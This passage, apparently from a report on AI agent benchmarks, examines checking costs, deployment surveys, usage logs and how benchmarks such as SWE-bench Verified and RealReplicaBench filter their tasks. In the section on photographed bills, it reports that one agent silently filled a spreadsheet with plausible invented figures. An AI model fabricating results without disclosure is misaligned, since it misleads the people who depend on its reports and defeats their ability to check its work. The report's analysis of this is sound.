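The agents wrote code even for design tasks, where people browsed templates and moved elements around on a canvas. For the web page, one agent drew an image with a Python library and another wrote HTML. In one design task, ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, a drawing program popular with designers, spent many steps working out how to use it, and went back to writing code. All the agents' web pages suited only laptops, whereas two of the three people made pages that also worked on phones and tablets. The instructions hadn't asked for this, but most companies would want it.

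An agent's use of code doesn't show that its task was exact. Anyone who classified tasks by looking for code in an agent's logs would count a web designer's job as software engineering. The use of code also makes the choice between an agent and a script less clear, since an agent given a one-off exact task may well write a small program, run it once and throw it away. If the task is likely to recur, the firm could ask for the program and keep it.

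People had an average success rate of 84.6%, compared with 47.3% for agents. Agents did better on writing (64.6%) and design (60.6%) than on data analysis (52.1%) or administrative computation (49.3%). This is only weak evidence against the view that agents struggle most with open-ended work, because there were only two writing tasks and two design tasks, and both writing tasks had a fairly standard structure. In addition, programs graded the work, and the researchers acknowledge that such grading may not capture everything that makes work good.

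Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work by how easily a program can do it. They would give agents readily programmable tasks, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leave people the tasks that rely on looking at things, such as copying figures from photographed bills. Logo design falls in between, because a program can produce a logo but designers don't normally work that way. The tasks this gives to agents are also the ones that suit a script, but in the study the alternative was usually a person editing a spreadsheet by hand, and nobody had a script ready. An exact task could easily pass from a person to an agent, and then to a script once the firm has done it often enough.

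The photographed bills are a good example of work that is hard to script and easy to check. One of the freelancers tried to read them with a program, got poor results and gave up. Some agents couldn't read them either, and one filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented figures without saying so. The models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or similar, so these failures are weak evidence of how well today's agents read images. But they show why checking can take a lot of work, because a spreadsheet of invented figures looks just like a correct one.

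### The cost of checking

Wang and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much a firm can spend on checking an agent's work. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39 and had a success rate of 50.3%. A firm could let the agent try first, check the result, and pay a person to redo the failures. If 50.3% is the chance of a usable result, the agent saves about $12.50 of human work per task (0.503 × $24.79). After subtracting the agent's cost, trying it first saves money only if checking costs less than about $10 per task. This estimate favors the agent, because the success rate includes credit for partly finished work and the calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure.

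Freelancers could use AI. Those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and repairing its work. The slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from only about three people. About a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI, and only a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task. The researchers note that these freelancers may also have been less skilled to begin with.

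Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the cost of checking central to an economic model of automation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give the task at position i two costs:

- cost to automate = i ÷ K, where K is the amount of computing and reusable knowledge available
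- cost to verify = w × t ÷ S, where w is the wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience

A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the wage, and worth verifying if verifying it costs less than the firm's budget for checking. The delay t before the result is known might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for an investment in a start-up. A checker with twice the experience halves the cost of verification if the wage stays the same. If experts' pay rises faster than their speed, verification by experts costs more.

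The two costs divide work into four regimes. The names below come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are guesses about where the accounting firm's work might fall.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: matching invoices to payments | Runaway Risk Zone: tax advice that may face an audit years later |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: persuading a client to pay | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing the firm's next partner |

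Catalini and colleagues claim that machines take over measurable tasks first, even creative or prestigious ones, and that the old division between routine and nonroutine work no longer explains what machines take over. They point out that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds.

If Catalini and colleagues are right, agents mostly receive checkable work, which is also what benchmarks contain, and the composition effect could be small. This contradicts the argument that scripts handle the checkable work and agents get the rest. The two views differ partly because Catalini and colleagues compare agents with people, in a model that has no separate category for ordinary software, while the argument about scripts is based on a comparison with software and mostly leaves people out. Combining them suggests that agents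 get work that is too irregular to script but still easy to check, like the photographed bills. Benchmark builders can easily include such tasks.

But the equations don't guarantee that agents will take over checkable work first. Suppose firms can afford to verify 60% of all tasks. If the cost of verifying a task is unrelated to how hard it is to automate, 40% of agents' work is too expensive to verify, whether agents can do half of all tasks or all of them. But if the tasks that are easiest to automate are also the cheapest to verify, firms can afford to check all the work of agents that can do half of all tasks, and agents take on the unaffordable 40% later. This second pattern seems likely, because developers train agents on tasks they can mark, but it is an extra assumption.

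Catalini and colleagues' prediction is closer to the case for optimistic benchmarks. Computing keeps making automation cheaper, but verification still depends on experienced people, who traditionally gained their experience by doing the junior work that agents are taking over. Competition may then push firms to use agents without checking them, especially if somebody else bears part of the cost of a mistake. In the freelancers' case, if checking a task costs $15, a careful firm pays a person $24.79 to do the task, while a less careful rival uses the agent's $2.39 version unchecked.

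That is a prediction from a model. Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given, and they don't test the model against records of how firms assign work. They also expect that better monitoring tools could make checking cheaper, and that insurance and liability rules could persuade firms to spend more on it. If firms do skip the checks, evaluators will have no record of whether the agents' work was acceptable.

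## Finding out which tasks agents are given

Theory doesn't settle whether agents mostly receive work that is easy to check, as Catalini and colleagues predict, or work that scripts don't do. Surveys of teams that run agents and usage logs from the companies that sell them can help, but both have large gaps. A firm that wants to know which tasks its own agents receive will probably have to keep its own records.

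### What teams that run agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or being piloted. These systems spanned 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

The study's 31 practitioners could choose several evaluation methods. They reported using human evaluation for 23 systems (74%), a language model as judge for 16 (52%) and rule-based checks for 13 (42%). With so few responses, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way even if the sample were random.

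The researchers think people do so much of the checking because customer support, human resources and compliance need expertise that rules can't capture. This is plausible, but when nobody has written a program to check the work, people also check work that a program could. At least five of the 31 systems used both rules and people, since 23 and 13 add up to 36.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. The other five built their own benchmarks, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. So a team can build a benchmark from its deployed work, but in some fields this is slow. Two teams needed months to collect and label data.

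Coding is one of the few fields where compilers and tests give quick feedback, so a coding agent can often correct a mistake before anyone sees it. Developers can also quickly find out whether a change to the agent has helped. The only team that let its agent explore without a fixed plan kept it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and ran strict automated checks on its work.

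The team whose agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment waits much longer to learn of some mistakes. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. If it prepares 200 requests a week and the insurer takes three weeks to reply, it could repeat a mistake in 600 requests before the first refusal arrives.

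The team uses expert review as well as the insurer's decisions to find errors. A language model scores its confidence in each of the agent's responses, and experts review the ones with low scores plus a random sample of the rest. This finds some errors earlier, but an expert who approves a request is still predicting what the insurer will decide.

The survey offers less evidence on why agents got the work. Only 39% of practitioners had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Of those who had compared them, 83% preferred the agent. But this figure doesn't separate software from people, and it comes from practitioners who went on to run an agent, so it can't show how often a script would have been the better choice.

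The way the researchers recruited teams also skews the sample. They started with contacts at large technology companies, found further teams through them, and advertised the survey at events and in online groups for agent builders. They advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### How deployers narrow the work

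The same teams put tight limits on their agents. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write bug reports for engineers. Another team's agent suggests repairs, which an engineer carries out. Of the agents' users, 52% were the organisation's own employees, who can catch a mistake before a customer sees it.

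These limits complicate the argument that agents are given work that rules cannot check. A job as a whole may be impossible to check by rules, while the part given to the agent is much easier to check. In the accounting firm, for example, a partner might ask an agent for only some pieces of a client plan, such as a list of the client's complaints from last year, the total of the unpaid invoices and two paragraphs on pensions. She would then decide for herself whether to mention the bill. A clerk could check the list and the total against the files, so only the paragraphs of the agent's work would need her judgment.

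Narrowing the work in this way lowers the share of deployed tasks that are vague and probably raises the acceptance rate on the vague ones that remain. Both effects would make a benchmark less optimistic. But a program may not be able to grade a task that a person can supervise, and the partner still has to read the paragraphs.

For 2025, the evidence that deployers narrow the work they give agents is stronger than the evidence that rules couldn't check that work. Teams directly described the limits on their own systems, while the claim about rules is the researchers' explanation for a survey answer.

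### What usage logs count

Logs cover far more work than interviews do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other companies build products on Claude, Anthropic's language model. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as opening a file or sending a message. Claude sorted the calls by field. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

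Software's share of tool calls can overstate its share of tasks, because coding takes a lot of calls. An agent fixing a bug may open dozens of files, edit several and run the tests after each edit, while an agent sending a meeting reminder may need only two or three calls. So although half of the calls are in software, benchmarks full of software tasks may not match agents' work, and agents may not work mostly where success is easiest to test.

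Suppose agents do 10 coding tasks with 40 calls each and 90 other tasks with 5 calls each. Coding accounts for 400 of the 850 calls, or 47%, but only 10% of the tasks. If a coding task takes k times as many calls as any other task, and coding accounts for half of all calls, then it accounts for 1/(k + 1) of all tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overweights work with many calls. It can't correct for this because it has no reliable way to tell which calls from its customers' agents belong to the same task.

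The design of an agent can also distort the record of which tasks it is given. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into small calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. A new version that split jobs more finely would increase coding's share of the log even if the amount of software being written stayed the same.

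Counting sessions instead of tool calls gives a very different picture, though for a different product. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with an agent for office work. Business operations made up 33.4% of them, content creation 16.4% and software development only 8.7%. Much of the difference must come from the product, since developers who want to write code generally use Claude Code. The sample also included at most a fixed number of sessions per hour, so it underweights busy hours.

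A third way to measure use is to count text in tokens, the small units that language models process. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of OpenAI's agent Codex, which started as a coding tool, with use of the chatbot ChatGPT. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% of active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of output tokens. A breakdown by tokens therefore mostly describes heavy users.

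Sessions are the best of these units for estimating how often staff will get bad work, although one session may contain several tasks. None of the categories distinguishes work by how hard it is to judge. In the Cowork data, "business process and operations" includes both reconciling spreadsheets, which someone can check line by line, and combining scattered updates into one report, where a reader may not notice that something important is missing.

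### What the logs suggest about supervision and vagueness

Anthropic also had Claude estimate whether a person was involved in each tool call. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

This looks like the reverse of what the 2025 interviews suggest, since people seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. However, the examples of highly complex tasks are writing a compiler and finding previously unknown security flaws. Both are hard to do but fairly easy to evaluate, because someone can compile programs with the compiler or try to exploit the flaw. People may leave agents alone on these tasks partly because a program can check the result.

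Anthropic offers two other explanations. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise differently. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, as they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

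The logs give some idea of how often instructions are incomplete. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The share of coding tasks that are underspecified may be different, because this count leaves out cases where the agent didn't notice a gap in its instructions and guessed. In another 35% of stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, which can also happen because the request left something open. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

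So even in software, the field that benchmarks cover best, people often start an agent on a task before they have told it everything it needs to know. Benchmarks with complete instructions leave out the work of dealing with that missing information.

### Whether the mix has moved

The mix of tasks changed quickly between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Over that period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes installing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. SWE-bench Verified most resembles fixing code, so it now represents a smaller part of what people do with Claude Code.

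People still made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, including what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This arrangement is looser than the fixed workflows of 2025, but in both, people settle much of what is vague before the agent acts.

Codex is also spreading beyond programmers. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers make up about 20% of its users, and their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Johnston and colleagues found that every group of users still uses it most for software work. Within OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, staff also use it for planning, recruiting and sales. OpenAI's employees know the models well and have no usage limits, so other firms may take a long time to use Codex this widely,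 if they ever do.

Tasks don't necessarily become vaguer when a wider range of people use agents. OpenAI notes that its non-technical staff regularly use Codex for automation and for transforming data. A recruiter might ask an agent to merge two lists of candidates, which is a familiar kind of task that a program could easily grade.

There is less evidence from the second half of 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard of usage data was still dated 26 June. Later publications say more about how much work agents do and how people supervise it than about which tasks they are given. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced,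 so staff are building tools to monitor agents instead. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

A person cannot check agents' work every ten steps at that volume. If other firms come to use agents as Anthropic does, the narrow, closely supervised tasks of 2025 will make up a smaller share of agents' work. But Anthropic makes the agents, so its use of them may be far from typical.

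The best comparison between agents' work and a whole job concerns scientists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions, published in November. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but by Anthropic's estimate it takes only 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists in the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. The gap is only approximate because sessions and hours are different units, but it suggests that scientists give AI a disproportionate amount of data analysis, a fairly technical part of their job.

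So the mix of tasks has moved away from repairing code. It has probably moved towards work that is harder to grade automatically, because a test suite can't be used to grade a report, but nobody has measured this directly.

Firms are also changing people's jobs to fit the agents. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a passage from the report about moving people towards work that AI can't do yet. As agents improve, managers who take this approach will keep changing which tasks they hand over, so a log of the tasks agents were given last year will be a poor guide to what they are given next year.

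### Work that never reaches an agent

All of these logs leave out the tasks that people never gave to an agent, which are the ones needed to test the argument about scripts. In the hundred-task example, scripts took 45 exact tasks, managers kept 25 vague ones, and agents received 15 of each. A second firm might have only 30 tasks, 15 exact and 15 vague, and give them all to agents. The agents' logs at the two firms would be identical, even though the first firm gave agents only 25% of its exact tasks and 37.5% of its vague ones. The argument about scripts is right only about the first firm, but no analysis of the logs could tell the two firms apart.

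Survey and usage data hint at which tasks people keep for themselves. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey responses from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks, so managers may be using Claude for spreadsheets but making decisions about staff themselves. The figures don't prove this, because managers may simply spend more of their computer time on spreadsheets than on management.

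Interviews with people who run agents have a similar gap. A firm that tried an agent on its client plans, disliked the results and gave up would not appear among the 86 deployed systems. If agents fail most often on vague work, the deployed systems do less of it than firms hoped to give them.

### Keeping a routing log

An organisation can fill this gap for itself by recording all of its candidate tasks, including those it never gives to an agent. For each task, it needs to note where the task went and why, and rate how well someone could check whether it was done successfully.

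The list of tasks should come from records of the work itself, such as calendars, ticket systems and the schedule of automatic jobs. A list based on the agent's own log has the same problem as the companies' data. The firm also has to decide what counts as one task. A reasonable rule is to count each piece of work that somebody will accept or reject as a whole. If a partner splits a client plan and gives part of it to an agent, the firm's log should have a line for each part and a note that they belong together. Otherwise, readers can't see how much the partner narrowed the work.

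Whoever decides whether an agent gets a task should write down why at the time. After an agent has botched a client letter, it is easy to misremember having always thought such letters too delicate. The reasons should also be specific. "Not suitable for AI" could mean that the agent can't access the files, that a mistake would be expensive, or that nobody could tell whether the work was right, and only the last reason concerns whether the work can be checked.

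Four levels are probably enough for the rating: a program can check the result, a person can compare it with a record, a person has to use judgment, or the answer comes only from later events. The rater shouldn't know who or what was assigned the task, since people may assume that anything a script does must be easy to check. Having a second person rate a sample of the tasks is useful, because if the two often disagree, the levels need clearer definitions.

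The accounting firm's log for one month might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Task | Number | Goes to | Reason | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert client files | 400 | Script | Rules fit on a page | Program |
| Match regular invoices | 840 | Script | Rules cover every case | Program |
| Resolve odd invoices | 60 | Agent | No rule covers them | Clerk compares with the order |
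| Draft replies to clients | 30 | Agent | Saves accountants' time | Accountant's judgment |
| Plan for a difficult client | 10 | Person | Could lose the client | Partner's judgment |
| Tax advice | 15 | Person | Mistakes are expensive | Possible audit years later |

Of the firm's 1,355 tasks, 55 (4%) need judgment or a long wait. Without the scripted work, the share is 55 of 115 (48%), and among the agent's own tasks it is 30 of 90 (33%). Scripts therefore make the agent's work much harder to check than the firm's work as a whole, and people's caution partly offsets this. Only the 33% could be calculated from the agent's log alone.

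The log should also record the hours or money spent on each entry, since a count of tasks can give a single important programming job almost no weight. If logging everything is too much work, the firm can pick days at random and log every task that starts on them. It shouldn't log a fixed number of tasks per day, because that would underweight busy days, as the hourly cap did in the Cowork sample.

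A one-month log is also too short for an accounting firm. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic found that tax-related conversations in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A firm that kept its log only in May would miss most of the tax season, when its mistakes matter most.

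## Checking which tasks a benchmark leaves out

The accounting firm can use its routing log to count the kinds of task its agent receives. To calculate the composition effect, it needs the same count for the benchmark, which is easy to get if the builders have published their tasks. But if the benchmark contains no client plans, the firm can't tell from the count whether the builders never came across any, threw them out because no program could grade them, or rewrote them until one could. To find out, it has to go through the builders' description of their work stage by stage.

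For each stage of task selection, a reviewer should note what the builders were counting, how many they had before and after, what rule they applied, and whether they changed the tasks they kept. The reviewer should then estimate whether agents would do better or worse on the discarded tasks than on the kept ones. Builders often publish the numbers and the rules but seldom run agents on the discarded tasks, so this estimate is usually a guess.

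### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

RealReplicaBench tests agents on the work of online merchants, such as choosing suppliers, listing products and booking freight. The team behind Accio Work, Alibaba's agent for merchants, built the benchmark, so they could start from records of what people had asked an agent to do. Few benchmark builders have such records, but even these omit tasks that merchants never gave to Accio.

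In *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes how the team narrowed down these records. The final stage kept tasks that the team could reproduce and for which someone could determine definitely whether the agent had succeeded. The last column of the table is guesswork based on the rule at each stage.

| What was left | Number | Share of previous stage | What may have gone |
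|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations | 1,600,000 | | Conversations that users abandoned |
| Workflows | 200,000 | 12.5% | Questions that needed no action |
| Workflows of high commercial value | 2,000 | 1% | Small everyday jobs |
| Reproducible, decidable tasks | 107 | 5.4% | Work that depends on live conditions or on taste |

The benchmark therefore has one task for about every 15,000 conversations.

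Alibaba's own account matches most of this. In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Zhang (2026), the president of Alibaba.com, gives the figures of 1.6 million, 200,000 and 107, but doesn't mention the 2,000. Zhang calls the benchmark CommerceAgentBench. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a language model for office work, also describes a CommerceAgentBench with 107 tasks in replicas of commercial services, so this is almost certainly the same benchmark under a new name. *拒绝「差不多」，电商模型测评迎来「最严厉的父亲」* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives all four numbers.

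The blogger describes the 200,000 items as workflows, while Zhang and 爱范儿 describe them as execution traces, which are records of what an agent did. One conversation could produce several traces or none, so 12.5% may not be the share of conversations the team kept. The 1% is also doubtful, because the blogger's wording suggests that the team grouped similar workflows together. If a hundred merchants ask for help listing a yoga mat and the team keeps one such task, the benchmark still covers that kind of work but loses the information that it is common.

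The stages may also bias the score in different directions. Choosing valuable work probably removes easy jobs, such as translating a short message, while requiring a decidable outcome removes work that is hard to judge.

Tasks can be messy even when a program can check the results. In one such task, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to get a laptop-stand project moving that day. The requirements are spread over ten emails, and the quantity changes partway through. The agent has to compare 20 suppliers, some with nearly identical names, and find the qualified one with the lowest landed cost, which includes expenses such as shipping. It must also flag three suspicious emails asking for payment to a different bank account, draft a reply to the chosen supplier and schedule a meeting. A program then checks the mailbox, the calendar and a summary file.

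But the builders could only give this task a definite right answer by deciding what the manager wants. A real manager might pay slightly more to a supplier who delivered on time last year, or might not have decided how much extra to pay for reliability. Similarly, a program can check that the yoga mat went on sale in the right category at the right price, but not whether the description would persuade anyone to buy it.

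The grading is also strict. The purchasing task has 42 checks in 23 groups, and an agent that fails any group gets no credit. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each group would complete the task only 63% of the time (0.98²³). This standard may be right for an order that someone is about to place, but a manager might accept work with a wrong meeting date that takes ten seconds to fix.

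The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 60, 65 or 66 of the 107 tasks, depending on which software connected it to its tools. The highest result, 66 tasks (61.7%), came from Alibaba's own software. Zhang reports that different models led in different categories of work, which would make the choice of model depend on a merchant's mix of tasks. That is plausible, but some of these leads may be luck, because the seven categories average only about 15 tasks each. A 60% success rate on 15 tasks has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

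### What a surviving share can show

A filter that keeps one task in twenty looks more suspicious than one that keeps nineteen, but the share alone can't show bias. Let k be the share of tasks a filter keeps. An agent's success on all the original tasks is an average of its success on the kept and removed ones, weighted by k and 1 − k. Subtracting that average from its success on the kept tasks gives the error that the filter causes:

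error = (1 − k) × (success on kept tasks − success on removed tasks)

The last stage of RealReplicaBench kept 5.4% of the workflows, so the share removed, 1 − k, is about 0.95. If an agent succeeds on 60% of the kept tasks but would succeed on only 50% of the removed ones, its score is about 9.5 points higher than it would be on all the workflows. A random sample of 107 workflows would also have kept 5.4%, but any error in the score from sampling would have been due to chance.

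The share of tasks a filter keeps limits how far it can shift the benchmark's score. Because success rates lie between 0 and 100%, a filter that keeps 95% of tasks can shift the score by at most 5 percentage points, while one that keeps 5% could shift it by up to 95.

Outsiders usually can't test agents on the tasks a benchmark removed, but a firm can estimate the effect of the benchmark's rule by applying it to its own log. In the accounting firm's log, a rule that requires a decidable outcome would keep the 60 unusual invoices that the agent resolved and drop its 30 replies to clients. If the firm accepts the agent's work on 65% of the invoices and 35% of the replies (made-up figures), it accepts 55% overall. A score based only on the invoices would therefore be 10 points too high for this firm.

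### Vague issues and unfair tests

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-benchVerified, gives an agent a report of a problem in a piece of software, called an issue, and asks it to change the code. It draws on about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular Python projects. It keeps only those that the maintainers merged, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. These filters left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

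SWE-bench's selection rules made automatic grading possible because every task has a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The rules also excluded documentation improvements, most code cleanup, and any request that the maintainers turned down. As a result, SWE-bench doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a request that isn't worth carrying out.

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, chosen at random. Three reviewers rated the clarity of each task's issue from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the issue was clear, a 1 that it had gaps but a sensible reading, a 2 that it was too vague to show what a good solution would be, and a 3 that the task was almost impossible to solve without more information. They used a similar scale to rate whether the tests would reject correct solutions, for example by requiring an error message whose exact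 wording the issue never mentions.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task that got a 2 or 3 on either scale, along with tasks that had other serious faults. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Those 500 are 21.8% of SWE-bench. The other 78.2% includes the rejected tasks, 595 tasks that reviewers never saw, and a few dozen that passed the review but weren't chosen.

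Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Removing tasks with unfair tests corrects a score that was too low because correct work was failing. Removing tasks with vague issues may make the score too high, since people who use agents do write vague requests. After the review, the success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise must be correction and some may be bias, but it is hard to say how much of each.

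One difficulty is that vague issues and unfair tests tend to occur together. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers issues in mobile apps, followed OpenAI's method and reported how often the two problems overlapped. Of its 541 candidate tasks, 84 had issues that were too vague, and 55 of those (65%) also had inadequate tests. Of the 457 tasks with clearer issues, only 44 (10%) had inadequate tests. This is probably because a test has to check for something definite. If an issue doesn't give the name of a new setting, the test will still require one particular name, which a programmer could only guess.

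Agents might not do badly in actual use on all the tasks screened out of SWE-bench Verified. A maintainer whose vague issue leaves a setting unnamed might accept any sensible name, and an agent that could ask a question would not have to guess. To find out whether the screening made the benchmark's scores overestimate how well agents do in actual use, someone would have to give agents the vague issues and let people judge the results.

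The screen removed only tests that were too strict, so lenient ones stayed. METR found that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes such lenient tests.

Other builders have copied OpenAI's guidelines with very different results.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Tasks that passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 | about 540 | 32% |
| *Multi-SWE-bench*  (2025) | 2,456 | 1,632 | 66% |
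| *MobileDev-Bench* | 541 | 407 | 75% |

The share of tasks that survives review depends on how builders combine the ratings as well as on the quality of the issues. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of flagging a task, independently of the others. If one flag is enough to remove a task, 49% of tasks go, but if it takes two, only 10% do. OpenAI used the first rule. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) also uses it, keeping an issue only if all three of its language-model reviewers rate it as clear enough. A low surviving share may therefore reflect cautious reviewing rather than vague issues.

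Reviewers also make mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found tasks that reviewers had marked as clear even though essential information was behind a web link that agents are not allowed to open during the evaluation. Reviewers had marked the tests for other tasks as adequate even though those tests required an exact error message that was missing from the task description. A reviewed benchmark may therefore still contain some of the tasks that the review was meant to exclude.

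Builders can also remove vagueness without removing any tasks. *GameDevBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-game development, asked reviewers to repair faulty tasks and to set aside those that would take more than about 15 minutes. One example in its guidelines is an instruction to change the skybox, the image of the sky around a game world, which could refer to three different settings. A reviewer can fix this by naming the setting. Repairs like this could remove every vague instruction from a benchmark, so an auditor should compare the original requests with the final wording wherever both are public.

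### Fields of work that benchmarks barely cover

Reconstructing one benchmark's filters can't show whether other benchmarks cover the work it leaves out. Wang and colleagues studied what 43 benchmarks collectively leave out. They used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, to create two classifications of work. One divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information. They then used GPT-5 to match each benchmark task to every job family and skill it involved.

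The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but the researchers classified only 10,288 of them. For large, repetitive benchmarks, they added tasks five at a time until further tasks covered little new work. This sampling affects the results because three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, hold 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample. The smaller share seems more sensible because WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks are mostly variations on one job. But neither count measures how much attention developers give a benchmark. SWE-bench and WebShop each supplied 300 tasks to the sample, regardless of how much each influences the design of new models.

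To check the model's classification, two people independently examined 90 tasks. Their agreement with the model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. The classification is therefore accurate enough to establish that computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, though they account for only 7.6% of US employment.

Classification errors matter more for fields with very few tasks. Management accounts for 1.4% of 19,179 classified examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%, or about 58 examples. (The total is larger than the sample, presumably because one task can count towards several fields.) If 9% of the classifications were wrong, that would be around 1,700 mistakes, and a small fraction of them could double or halve the legal figure, though legal work would still be rare in the benchmarks.

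The benchmarks rarely cover management, law, or architecture and engineering, even though most of the work in these fields is done on a computer. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight jobs by how important each skill is to them. The benchmarks include almost no tasks that involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

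A benchmark can also include a field without testing much of it. The 43 benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 job families, but a single simplified task is enough for a family to count as covered. Only 8.5% of examples involve more than three fields, and 27% need only one skill. By contrast, a manager deciding whether to close an office would draw on finance, law and personnel, and would have to talk to people in all three.

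Wang and colleagues measured this mismatch but only inferred that it arose because some tasks are more convenient for benchmark builders. Other explanations also fit the data. Builders are mostly computer scientists and know what good code looks like. Millions of software projects are public, while companies' management decisions are not. Coding agents also have many paying customers, and the researchers acknowledge that better programming could help agents in other fields. The history of RealReplicaBench is more direct evidence for the convenience explanation, because its builders had about 2,000 valuable workflows and chose among them partly by whether the outcome was decidable. But it doesn't explain why builders choose one field over another, since these workflows were all in the same field.

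The mismatch with employment is also different from the composition effect, which depends on the tasks that people give to agents. A benchmark made up mostly of programming tasks may represent Anthropic's sample of tool calls better than one that matches the labour market, though it would represent the office work in Claude Cowork poorly. A benchmark that copied US employment exactly would include cooking and bricklaying, which nobody gives to an office agent. The employment comparison is more useful for estimating how much of the economy agents could eventually affect than for helping a firm decide whether to trust a score.

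### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

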